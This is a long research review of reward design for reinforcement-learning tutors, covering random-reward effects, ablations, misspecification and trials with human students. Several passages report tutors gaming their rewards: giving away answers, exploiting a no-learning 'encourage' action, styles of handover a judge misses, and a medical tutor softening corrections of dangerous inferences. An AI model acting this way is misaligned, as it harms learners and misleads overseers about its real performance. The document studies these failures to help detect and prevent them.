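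In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used group-relative training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and as a control gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. A new reward that raised this model's score by 20 points would therefore have done no better than random rewards.

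Models from other families, Llama and OLMo 2, barely improved with random rewards or got worse. TutorRL and PEARL both start from Qwen models, though not from this mathematical version. Whether random rewards would change how those models tutor is an open question.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

Random rewards favour no response over another, so on average they should leave the model unchanged. Shao and colleagues suspected that the model changes anyway because of the cap on how far a single update can usefully move a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Rewards given by chance would then strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it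 didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives the bias created by the cap as its main explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for it. Under two algorithms without the cap, random rewards left performance flat. Under group-relative training, performance rose with one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and fell with another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite, with gains in runs without the cap and declines in some runs with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the cap. Their runs without the cap are stronger evidence than this calculation, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero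 while a small bias accumulates.

Another explanation is that the test was already in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Qwen2.5 on freshly generated arithmetic problems and found steady gains only with correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards, and found no such mechanism in Llama. Memorisation probably explains some of the gain for that model and test. But Chen and colleagues saw little gain in a smaller Qwen model whose training data may have included the same test, so memorisation alone isn't enough to produce the gain.

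Chen and colleagues propose that wrong rewards harm stronger models less. They estimate the average damage from random rewards as n(G − n)/G, where n is the number of correct responses out of G. The damage is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve, because a smaller loss relative to correct rewards doesn't imply any improvement.

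*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial experiment to separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the responses it learned from. The experiment used two saved versions of OLMo 2, the later one from just after its developers switched to more selective training data. Each version learned from its own responses and from the other's, with identical random rewards. The paper reports mean gains in percentage points on newly generated arithmetic problems, over 16 runs for each combination of learner and responses.

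| | Earlier model learns | Later model learns |
|---|---|---|
| From the earlier model's responses | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| From the later model's responses | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later model gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. Leaked answers can't explain it either, since the problems were new. The interaction is 13.7 − 4.5 − 2.9 + 0.6 = 6.9 points. In another experiment, a model trained on random strings of tokens improved substantially in some runs if the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and hardly at all without it. Tutoring models usually train with a prompt that describes good teaching, so training might strengthen the teaching the prompt describes even if the reward does not.

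The problems used in training matter too. Clay and colleagues reproduced the gain for Qwen with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts the gain nearly vanished on one test and the score fell on another. Training a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards cut its accuracy on school-level problems from 86% to about 32%.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers of this kind set the starting score too low, because a better prompt would have raised it without any training. Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points, most of the gain that random rewards produced.

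As of late 2026, no single explanation fits all these results. It is fairly clear that the effect is real for some models, that it also depends on the prompts and the algorithm, and that random rewards mostly bring out abilities the model already had. That is reason enough to run the control for a tutoring reward rather than assume its result.

The control run has to match the real training closely. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, a 2026 paper on how control over rewards affects later learning, pairs each model with a twin that receives the same sequence of rewards whatever it answers. For a tutor, the program could score the eight dialogues in a group as usual and then shuffle the scores among them. The size and spread of the rewards would stay the same, but each dialogue's reward would no longer depend on its teaching. The format and length terms need shuffling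 as well, or the control run will still learn from them.

The control also needs the same training before reinforcement learning. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), a control model received no examples of three physical effects but learned one of them anyway. General warm-up training had raised its chance of a correct response from 0 to between 0.2% and 1.1%, which was enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. PEARL's tutor trained on 193,000 examples from a larger model before reinforcement learning, so it may have learned many of the rewarded habits then.

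### Seeds and retuning

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, one run took the later model from 13.5% to 80.0% on the earlier model's responses. That run accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points, and the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a case in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. An ablation with one run per version could have made the same reward look either sound or disastrous.

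Suppose a tutor's handover rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of 7.1 points with one run each and 3.2 with five. An interaction combines four versions and has a standard error of 4.5 points with five runs each, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many runs per version.

Removing a reward term without retuning can overstate the term's importance. Designers usually adjust the weights and the learning rate until the full reward works well, then remove a term and leave everything else alone. Suppose the full reward scores 8, and the reduced one scores 5 with the old settings but 7.5 after a few adjustments. Removing the term lowers the score by 3 points without retuning but by only 0.5 with it. The smaller difference shows how much a good tutor needs the term. In UCO's ablation, changing one penalty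 weight mattered about as much as deleting the progress term. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case, in which random errors in the reward appeared to cause a loss of up to 30.7 points, but restoring the usual cap on updates recovered about 6. For a fair comparison, every version should get the same number of tuning attempts and be tested on problems not used for tuning.

### A design for testing one teaching term

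Suppose a designer wants to know whether rewarding a tutor for asking students to justify their answers improves learning. The experiment could train three versions:

- **Real:** each dialogue keeps its own score for justification.
- **Shuffled:** the program deals those scores out at random within each group of eight.
- **Absent:** the reward has no such term.

Comparing tutors trained with real and shuffled justification scores isolates the effect of the information in that term, because both rewards have the same number of terms and the scores have the same spread. Normalising each term separately, with fixed weights, keeps the other terms' influence the same. Comparing shuffled scores with absent ones shows the effect of the added noise alone. Another tutor, trained with every term shuffled, would show how much of the result comes from training alone.

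Asking for justification may work only if the tutor can't supply the answer, so the design should test each of the three versions with a handover penalty on and off. It should also use two starting models from different families, in case the result is specific to Qwen. That makes 12 combinations, or 60 runs with five seeds each. With the same standard deviation of 5 points, the average difference between real and shuffled scores would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the estimate of how the penalty changes that difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points.

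The outcome should be a simulated student's score on new problems that the judge does not mark, and the tutor should not have trained with that student. The judge's score for justification can still be used to check whether the term changed the tutor's behaviour. Researchers should also check dialogue length, because a tutor that asks for reasons may simply talk for longer. If it does, they should repeat the comparison with a fixed number of turns. They should choose the main outcome, the number of seeds and the smallest difference worth acting on before seeing any results.

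A positive result would support a claim about these simulated students. To make a claim about people, the researchers would have to randomly assign human students to several separately trained tutors with the reward term and several without it, and treat each tutor as one observation. Dividing a thousand students between one tutor with the term and one without would compare those two tutors precisely, but luck in training could still account for the difference.

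## Kinds of specification error and how each appears in a tutor's behaviour

An ablation can show what each reward term does, but a reward can encourage the wrong kind of teaching even when all its terms work. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted specification errors into three kinds. They chose a true reward for each of four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then trained agents on a total of nine faulty substitutes.

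| Error | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | It counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | It uses a different measure to stand for the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | It measures only part of the relevant time or place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, but the passengers on the ramp remained stuck there.

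Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. In four cases the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Wrong weights look fairly harmless in the table, whose counts come from varying network size. In the Atari game, though, a wrong weight that did no harm as networks grew lowered the true reward when training went on longer.

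TutorRL, a language-model tutor with only 7 billion parameters, learned to give away the answer in most dialogues when it was trained without a penalty. Neither TutorRL nor EDUARDO compares tutors of different sizes trained on the same faulty reward, so it is unclear whether tutors show the same sudden drops as they get larger. If they do, a designer who tests a reward on a small tutor may see good teaching but get quite different behaviour from a larger one.

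### Encouragement that pays better than teaching

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a tutor that teaches 27 Python concepts. The tutor has eight actions, from encouraging the student to setting a hard challenge, each scored from 0 to 1 for how much thinking it demands. "Encourage" scores 0 and never raises mastery, but it raises engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action. They ran 120 sessions of 150 actions each, 30 for each of four versions of the tutor.

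| Reward | Share of "encourage" | Average demand | Mastery gain, by type of learner | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.281 | 0.011–0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.393 | 0.014–0.021 | 0.105 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.308 | 0.010–0.016 | 0.317 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.013–0.022 | 0.102 |

The mixed reward gives mastery a weight of 50%, engagement 30% and the suitability of the action 20%. The tutor with this reward still chose "encourage" in 32.6% of interactions, more often than the tutor with the engagement reward alone.

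Mastery's 50% weight is misleading, because the program rescales each term before weighting it. It multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. One encouragement can therefore earn 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72. Olukola and Rahimi put a typical rise in mastery at around 0.01, which earns 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Even the mastery-only tutor raised mastery by an average of about 0.003 per action, which would earn 0.16. Olukola and Rahimi leave the rescaling out of their explanation and value an encouragement at 0.24. The comparison is rough because other actions also affect engagement, but engagement clearly counted for more than its nominal weight suggests.

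Poor policy learning may account for some of the mixed tutor's 32.6% encouragement rate, since the engagement-only tutor had the most to gain from encouraging students and did it less. When the researchers removed one of the constraints from the fourth version, some sessions used mostly one action, with 133 encouragements out of 150 in one and 140 worked examples in another. If the mixed tutor behaved similarly, its rate is an average over very different sessions and not a steady preference.

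### Testing the fall from 0.317 to 0.102

The severity index multiplies two numbers. One is the tutor's total reward divided by the highest total among the four versions. The other combines the rates at which the tutor breaks three rules:

- mastery must rise by a minimum amount over every ten actions;
- the average demand of every ten actions must be at least 0.4;
- after rescaling, total engagement reward must not exceed 1.2 times total mastery reward.

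With violation rates v₁, v₂ and v₃, the index is

(reward / highest reward) × √[(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) / 3].

A tutor scores high only if it earns a lot of reward and breaks the rules often. The mixed tutor scored 0.524 × 0.606 = 0.317. The constrained version used the same reward, but the program blocked concepts whose prerequisites the student lacked and enforced the rule on demand. It scored 0.433 × 0.237 = 0.102.

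The exploit was part of the simulator's design. Olukola and Rahimi call "encourage" a worst-case abstraction and note that real encouragement can keep a struggling student going. Their result shows that a tutor can find such an exploit and that a mixed reward may not prevent this. It provides little evidence of how often real tutoring systems contain such exploits.

The rule on demand also counts twice in the comparison, because the program enforces it during training and then includes it in the index. Without that rule, the index still falls from about 0.32 to 0.12, so most of the improvement remains. But the mastery-only tutor, which has no constraints, then scores 0.09. In this simulator, dropping engagement from the reward worked about as well as constraining it.

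Even that comparison is shaky, because the index appears to measure each tutor's reward in its own units. The mastery-only tutor's total of 47.5 is almost exactly its mastery gain multiplied by 100. If the program had multiplied by 200 instead, the index would have doubled to 0.21 with no change in the tutor's behaviour. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two mixed tutors, because they share a reward.

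It is less clear that the constraints helped students learn. The constrained tutor's mastery gains were somewhat higher than the mixed tutor's, but the difference was not statistically significant for any type of learner. The result of removing the prerequisite block is also odd, because the tutor then broke the demand rule in 60.4% of ten-action windows, up from 5.8%, although the program was supposedly still enforcing that rule. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to less varied teaching, but a rule broken that often was hardly being enforced, so the test may have switched off more than one constraint.

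### Two shortcuts in a medical tutor

A reward that measures the wrong concept is harder to repair than one with the wrong weights, because the measure can't distinguish good teaching from a shortcut. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such shortcuts from early experiments in training a language model to lead groups of medical students through simulated ward rounds.

The designers wanted students to learn how to reach a diagnosis, but the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct one, so the tutor revealed it early. This is the same answer handover seen with mathematics problems.

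When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or withheld its correction when a student proposed a dangerous medical inference. Friendliness may well help students learn in most conversations, which is presumably why someone would reward it, but it conflicts with learning when a student is wrong and the tutor matters most. He et al. don't report how often either shortcut occurred.

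### Rewards that stop measuring too soon

Pan and colleagues' example of wrong scope is a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A tutoring platform could make the same mistake by testing only the students who finish a course. Suppose half the students would score 0.9 and half 0.5, so the average would be 0.7. If the tutor's pace drives away the weaker half, the measured average rises to 0.9 although nobody has learned more.

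A horizon error is a scope error in which the reward covers the wrong span of time. Someone reading the reward function won't see it, because designers usually set the episode length in the training code. For example, EDUARDO's episodes each cover a single problem, which probably contributed to the loss of independent work. The student model can have a related gap, as in PedagoReLearn, where the student never forgets.

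Olukola and Rahimi's tutor has an even shorter horizon. Its algorithm, a contextual bandit, picks each action for its expected immediate reward. Even if mastery made up 90% of the mixed reward, an exercise would get no credit for learning that appears ten actions later.

### What judges miss and where thresholds fall

An LLM judge can grade only what it is shown. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of rewards for simulated robots, compared people's ratings of videos with each task's benchmark scores. The two agreed fairly well on simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on assisting patients (0.36), where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's arm at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the videos, but tutoring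 transcripts have the same limitation. They may contain excellent questions and correct replies without showing whether the student could solve the next problem alone.

Training also favours behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose good teaching earns an average reward of 0.2, while handing over the answer earns 0.5 if the judge misses it and −0.2 if the judge catches it. If the judge misses one style of handover 60% of the time, that style earns an average of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. This is more than good teaching earns, so training shifts towards that style, even if the judge catches every other kind of handover. A judge's accuracy on ordinary dialogues therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the dialogues that a trained tutor produces.

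Thresholds also cause specification errors. Olukola and Rahimi first required mastery to rise by 0.02 over ten actions, and every version of the tutor failed every time. They then lowered the requirement to 0.0023 so that the mastery-only tutor would pass about 75% of the time. The new threshold separates the tutors better, but it measures progress relative to one simulated tutor rather than to what a student needs.

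A tutor can end up barely meeting a threshold. The constrained tutor's average demand was 0.433, just above the required 0.4. When the researchers lowered the demand scores of the six intermediate actions by 20% and rescored the same sessions, its violations rose from 6% to 74%. A tutor can also meet the required average without serving its purpose. For example, six encouragements with a demand of 0 and four of the hardest challenges with a demand of 1 average exactly 0.4.

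### Four ways to repair a reward

| Repair | What it prevents | What new error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The tutor ignoring a goal completely | Enough of one thing can make up for any failure in another |
| Pass-or-fail gate | The tutor making up for a violation with gains elsewhere | A judge's mistake decides the whole reward, and all failures count the same |
| Action mask | The forbidden action, even early in training | A wrong estimate of mastery locks a student out of suitable work |
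| Constrained optimisation | Average violations above a set budget | The tutor can use up the whole budget, which may be too generous |

ClinTutor-R1 gives some evidence on gates and weights. A judge scores each response on seven criteria, and the reward is normally the sum. If the response scores below zero on medical accuracy, patient safety or required format, a fixed −15 replaces the sum. When He and colleagues removed this gate, the score for medical professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases, while the score for teaching strategy barely changed. The safety criteria presumably still counted towards the sum, so weights alone were not enough to prevent the drop. The scores come from another language model, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

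The veto applied to 8% to 12% of responses early in training and to fewer than 2% later. He and colleagues conclude that the tutor learned the boundaries. Some of the drop probably came from better formatting, since a malformed response also triggers the veto, and some could come from errors the judge doesn't detect.

A large penalty can also shrink the differences between the other responses in group-relative training. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight score 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. If the eighth scores 5, the difference in advantage between a 6 and a 4 is 2.8. If the eighth gets −15, the standard deviation increases and the difference falls to 0.3. At a veto rate of 10%, 57% of such groups would contain at least one vetoed response, and the policy would learn little from them about good teaching. A smaller penalty would still rank the unsafe response last and would preserve more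 of the other differences.

A mask gives the firmest guarantee, because the tutor can't take an action the program has removed, however much reward it would bring. But a mask on prerequisites doesn't block "encourage", which has none, so the tutor can still exploit that action. The mask also depends on the estimate of mastery, so a student who understands algebra but makes careless slips may wait a long time for the next topic. Slower learners also get a narrower choice of work for longer.

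Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, combine such a mask with constrained optimisation. The reward is engagement alone, and the designer sets a budget for each kind of violation. Training then adjusts a penalty weight for each one:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (violations − budget)).

MC-CPO raises the penalty weight while violations exceed the budget and lowers it when they are below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. In the simplest test, an exploit earns 1 and breaks a rule, while teaching earns 0.6 and breaks none. With any fixed penalty below 0.4, the exploit still earns more than teaching. The adjustable weight rose until teaching was the better choice, and the tutor earned 0.600. A tutor trained without constraints earned almost nothing once the exploit was blocked, because it had learned only the exploit. However, a filter that switched to teaching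 whenever it blocked the exploit would have done as well as MC-CPO.

The larger tests are less convincing. With 25 simulated concepts, the method met all its budgets in 8 of 10 runs. In two simulations that the researchers built from real students' records, it did so in 2 of 10 runs in the first and in none in the second. Average mastery gains in these two simulations rose by 54% and 18%, respectively. The budgets were also lenient, since each was 90% of the unconstrained tutor's violations with a 10% tolerance, so a tutor could pass with 99% of the original violations.

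Olukola and Rahimi conclude that penalty weights don't work in this setting, since the tutors they trained with penalties matched the unconstrained ones to every printed digit. This match is suspicious because training with penalties should have moved the tutors at least some way towards MC-CPO's behaviour. With 15 concepts, the penalised reward subtracts one kind of violation in full and another at half weight. On the reported figures, the MC-CPO tutor would score about 9.2 under that reward and the unconstrained tutor about 7.0. Most likely, the penalties never took effect. The baseline results for one of the student-record environments also repeat those of the purely simulated one. The experiments therefore don't establish that constraints work better than weights.

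Another problem with keeping engagement as the whole reward is that teaching enters only through the budgets, so once the tutor has met them, it gets no extra reward for teaching better. When a usable measure of learning exists, it seems better to reward that measure and keep constraints for the few things a tutor must never do.

### How errors survive the design process

Most designers test a reward by training with it and looking at the result. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and asked some of the researchers how they had written their rewards. All eight teams that answered had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Yet seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving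 the car parked.

A designer who adjusts a reward function by trial and error can fix only the errors they notice. They will see at once from the transcripts that a tutor dictates every answer, but they may miss a tutor that does so in 5% of conversations. If they read 20 transcripts, they have a 36% chance of seeing no example. Each round of adjustment removes the more obvious errors, so those that remain are harder to find.

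The adjusted reward may also suit only the conditions of the test. Knox and colleagues point out that designers tune it to one learning algorithm and probably to shorter training runs than the final one. For a tutor, the conditions also include one simulated student and one judge. The underlying problem, according to Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) in *Inverse Reward Design*, is that designers make sure the reward works in the situations they imagine, but the agent later meets others. They propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the imagined situations, and having the agent act cautiously elsewhere. A tutor trained this way might fall back on a standard lesson when a student behaves unlike any in training.

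Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design in a 2023 paper whose title includes the phrase "overfitting and invalid task specifications". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites them for the point that this process is laborious and error-prone even for experts. It examines systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot with it and uses the results to revise it. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the later ones mostly adjusted coefficients rather than the structure of the reward. Only four of the 30 design choices that the researchers tested clearly helped.

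If the same holds for tutors, repeated revision will mainly correct wrong weights, and a tutor rewarded for friendliness will still be rewarded for it after ten rounds of tuning. The robot study also shows that a policy can score well and behave badly. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place could earn similar scores.

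Looking at behaviour is still worthwhile if the designer learns the right thing from it. Knox et al. accept changes to a reward when the designer learns something new about the goal from the behaviour. He et al. made this kind of change in response to early diagnoses, adding criteria for how the group reaches its answer rather than just lowering a weight.

A designer can find some reward errors without training a policy, by taking two lessons that any teacher would rank in the same order and checking whether the reward function gives the better one a higher score. In EDUARDO's reward, a lesson that leaves a student much worse off scores higher if the tutor also gives away the answer, and this check would have exposed that flaw. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the same idea to measure how well a reward function's rankings match a person's, though the measure is only as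 reliable as the preferences people state.

| Error | Symptom in the tutor | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | One cheap action crowds out the others | Calculate what each action earns after all rescaling, and compare the reward's ranking of lessons with teachers' rankings |
| Wrong concept | The reward rises but independent test scores don't | Test students on new problems, without the tutor, using a measure outside the reward |
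| Wrong scope | Gains on rewarded material or students, losses elsewhere | Test other skills, and include students who left |
| Horizon too short | Fading, review and independent work disappear | Retrain with longer episodes and a delayed test |
| Judge error | The training judge's scores rise but teachers' ratings don't | Ask teachers to grade the highest-scoring dialogues without seeing the scores |
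| Wrong threshold | Behaviour gathers just inside the limit, or every tutor passes or fails | Move the threshold by 20% in each direction, retrain, and compare learning |
| Reward tuned to the test conditions | Good teaching disappears with a new student model or longer training | Fix the reward, then train with a different algorithm, student model and duration |

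## Experiments with human learners

Several checks for reward errors require a test that is not part of the reward, and the most informative one is a test of human students. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly on policies that choose the next exercise rather than write messages. A review published in 2019 found 41 such experiments in 34 papers. In each one, researchers fitted a policy or a model of the student to data, then compared the resulting policy with another way of ordering the teaching.

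In about half of the experiments, the learned policy did significantly better than every alternative, usually on a test after teaching or on time to mastery. The exact share is between 51% and 58%, but it is unclear because the review's totals don't agree. The review lists 21 successes out of 36 experiments rather than 41, and its result categories add up to 40. Four more experiments found a benefit only for lower-performing students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one the baseline did better.

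The results depended heavily on what the policy had to choose.

| What the policy chose | Results |
|---|---|
| The next item in a list of unrelated pairs, such as foreign words and their translations | 11 of 14 beat the baselines, 2 found no difference, 1 lost |
| The next example of an unfamiliar concept | Most beat at least some baselines |
| The type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve | 4 of 10 beat the baselines, and 4 more helped only lower performers |
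| The next exercise in a subject whose parts depend on one another | None clearly beat all the baselines |

Two further experiments optimised measures other than learning, and both improved them. ADVISOR reduced the time students spent per problem, and the experiment with the Refraction game increased the number of levels players completed.

Vocabulary is a favourable case because learning one word has little effect on learning another, so a designer can fit a small memory model to each word separately, as Atkinson did. In mathematics, what an exercise teaches depends on what the student already knows. A course with 12 topics, each either learned or not, has 4,096 possible states of knowledge. The fractions tutor described earlier had 155 activities, so the first three alone could be chosen and ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Its designers began with data from about 1,000 students,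 so they had to rely on a model to predict the effect of nearly every sequence.

Results also depend on the setting. Students in the vocabulary experiments usually met the words only in the experiment, while children using a fractions tutor were presumably also learning fractions in class, which adds variation unrelated to the policy. Of the 15 classroom experiments, only three found a learned policy significantly better than the baselines, and four found a benefit for some students.

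### Learning theory or weak baselines

The reviewers think learned policies did best when theories from psychology constrained them. The strongest support comes from comparisons within vocabulary teaching, where only the memory model changes. Policies based on a model without forgetting mostly failed to beat simple baselines, while those based on more realistic models did better (see the section on simulated students). The one defeat for a learned policy also fits this pattern. That policy used Atkinson's model, fitted to data, and lost to a "baseline" that was itself an adaptive policy, built on a more detailed theory of memory with parameters that its designers had not fitted to data.

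The comparison between kinds of task is weaker evidence. Vocabulary and mathematics experiments differ in the theory available, but also in the independence of the items, the students' prior knowledge and the setting. Also, the policies that chose between types of activity did fairly well with models built entirely from data. The reviewers point out that those policies had only two or three actions to choose from, in an area where psychologists already knew that order matters. That explanation is reasonable, but it broadens "theory" to include the student model, the choice of actions and the choice of problem, and researchers can get one of these right without the others.

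Weak baselines are a serious alternative explanation for the reported benefits. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for all or some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other learned policies that had not been shown to work. Of the other 17 experiments, which found no such benefit, only 6 used baselines this weak. A learned policy that beats random ordering shows that order matters, but a teacher's sequence might have done just as well.

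Random order can be a reasonable policy. In vocabulary practice, it spaces the repetitions fairly evenly, and a random mix of worked examples and problems gives students some of each. A few vocabulary experiments also used stronger baselines. In 2014, Lindsey and colleagues tested their policy against one schedule that spaced out units of words and another that taught them in blocks. Theory probably helped with vocabulary, where the evidence includes both changes of model and decent baselines. For choosing between activities, the experiments don't show whether a simple rule, such as starting with worked examples and then switching to problems, would work equally well.

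Counting significant results can also give too favourable a picture. Many of the successes had effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in the order of exercises. With 25 students in each group, an observed difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, so small experiments that succeed tend to overestimate the benefit. Those without a significant result may never be published. The reviewers included an unpublished experiment of their own on the fractions tutor, which had found no difference.

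### Maximising a reward and minimising it

Chi and colleagues used a design that tests whether a reward contains useful information about teaching. In *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter*, they used records of earlier students in a physics tutor to derive one policy that maximised normalised learning gain and another that minimised it. At each step, the policies determined whether the tutor should tell the student the next step or ask for it, and whether the student should justify it. Both groups covered the same content, and the students under the maximising policy learned more.

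The two policies came from the same kind of data and chose from the same actions. They differed only in that one was trained to maximize the estimated reward and the other to minimize it. If that estimate were pure noise, both policies would be arbitrary and neither group should do better on average. A gap in the expected direction therefore shows that the decisions affect learning and that the reward estimated from old students has some predictive value for new ones.

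The same design could test a proxy reward. A researcher might train one policy to maximise correct answers during practice and another to minimise them, then test both groups a week later. In Atkinson's experiment, the group with the fewest correct answers during the session remembered the most, which suggests that the minimising policy could produce higher test scores. Such a result would show that the proxy favoured the policy that led to worse retention, even if both policies had been optimised perfectly.

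A gap between the two policies doesn't show that the maximising policy is worth using. Suppose ordinary teaching produces a gain of 0.50, the maximising policy also produces 0.50, and the minimising policy produces 0.35. The difference of 0.15 comes entirely from the minimising policy making teaching worse. A third group with a sensible baseline would reveal this. A result with no gap is harder to interpret, because the decisions may not matter, the reward may be too noisy, or the policy may not observe enough about the student.

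### A course that learned from its own students

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) tested a policy that learned during the experiment, starting without any records of earlier students. More than 1,000 people took an online linear algebra course with 12 activities and a six-question test before and after. One group followed a fixed sequence, another chose its own activities, and the third had the policy choose each activity or send the learner to the final test.

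The designers wanted large gains from few activities. A natural way to write this is gain divided by the number of activities, but they used a difference:

total reward = 1 + newly correct answers − 0.2 × activities.

A newly correct answer is one that was wrong on the first test and right on the second. Under this reward, an activity is worth assigning if it's expected to produce more than 0.2 newly correct answers. A ratio would have rewarded the program for stopping too soon.

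| Activities | Newly correct answers | Ratio | Bassen and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The ratio is highest for a course that ends after one activity, while the difference favours the longer courses.

The program received 1 point each time it assigned an activity and lost all those points at the end of the course. Bassen and colleagues found in simulations that this encouraged it to try longer and more varied courses. Without discounting, these points form a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the number of activities assigned so far, reset to zero at the end. Discounting makes the term slightly favour long courses, because the final loss is discounted more than the earlier gains.

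The reward also ignores answers that were right on the first test and wrong on the second. Bassen and colleagues meant this to remove the effect of lucky guesses and slips, and it made training faster and more consistent. But it also means the reward doesn't penalize a course that confuses learners about something they already knew. Because the reward compares only two tests, the program can't increase it by making learners forget and relearn, as a tutor could if it were rewarded for every rise in mastery.

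Among people who finished the course, those in the program's group gained more than those who followed the fixed sequence and about as much as those who chose for themselves. They did fewer activities than either of the other groups. Dropout in the program's group was lower than in the self-directed group and about the same as in the fixed-sequence group.

The comparison with the fixed sequence is therefore fairly convincing. The comparison with self-direction is harder to interpret, because more people dropped out of that group and those who stayed may have been keener or better prepared. By the 2019 review's criteria, the result for learning is mixed, since the program beat one baseline and matched the other. It is still encouraging for a subject whose parts depend on one another, though it probably helped that there were only 12 activities and none could be repeated.

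### Newer trials and who benefits

The field has kept growing, and a 2025 review of reinforcement learning in education covers 89 manuscripts from 2000 to 2024, though its scope is wider than controlled comparisons of teaching policies. Results from individual trials can still easily look stronger than they are.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* reports a trial that compared two learned policies with a condition called Expert, with 26 or 27 students in each group. All three groups improved significantly from the first test to the second. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.53 and 0.56 for the learned policies and 0.30 for Expert. The paper describes this difference as consistent with better teaching by adaptive policies.

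But an effect size of this kind also depends on how much the students' gains vary. If two groups of 27 both gain 0.10 on average, partial eta squared is 0.51 for a group whose gains have a standard deviation of 0.10 and 0.32 for one whose gains have a standard deviation of 0.15. A gap as large as the one in the trial can therefore appear when both groups learned the same amount. The order of the two learned policies also reversed on a second test, whose questions closely matched those on the first. Only a direct comparison between groups can show which policy taught more. With groups this small, a one-sided test would fail more often than not to detect a true difference of less than about 0.45 standard deviations.

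Real benefits may be much smaller. The adaptive Python course in Taipei raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with an ordinary two-sided test.

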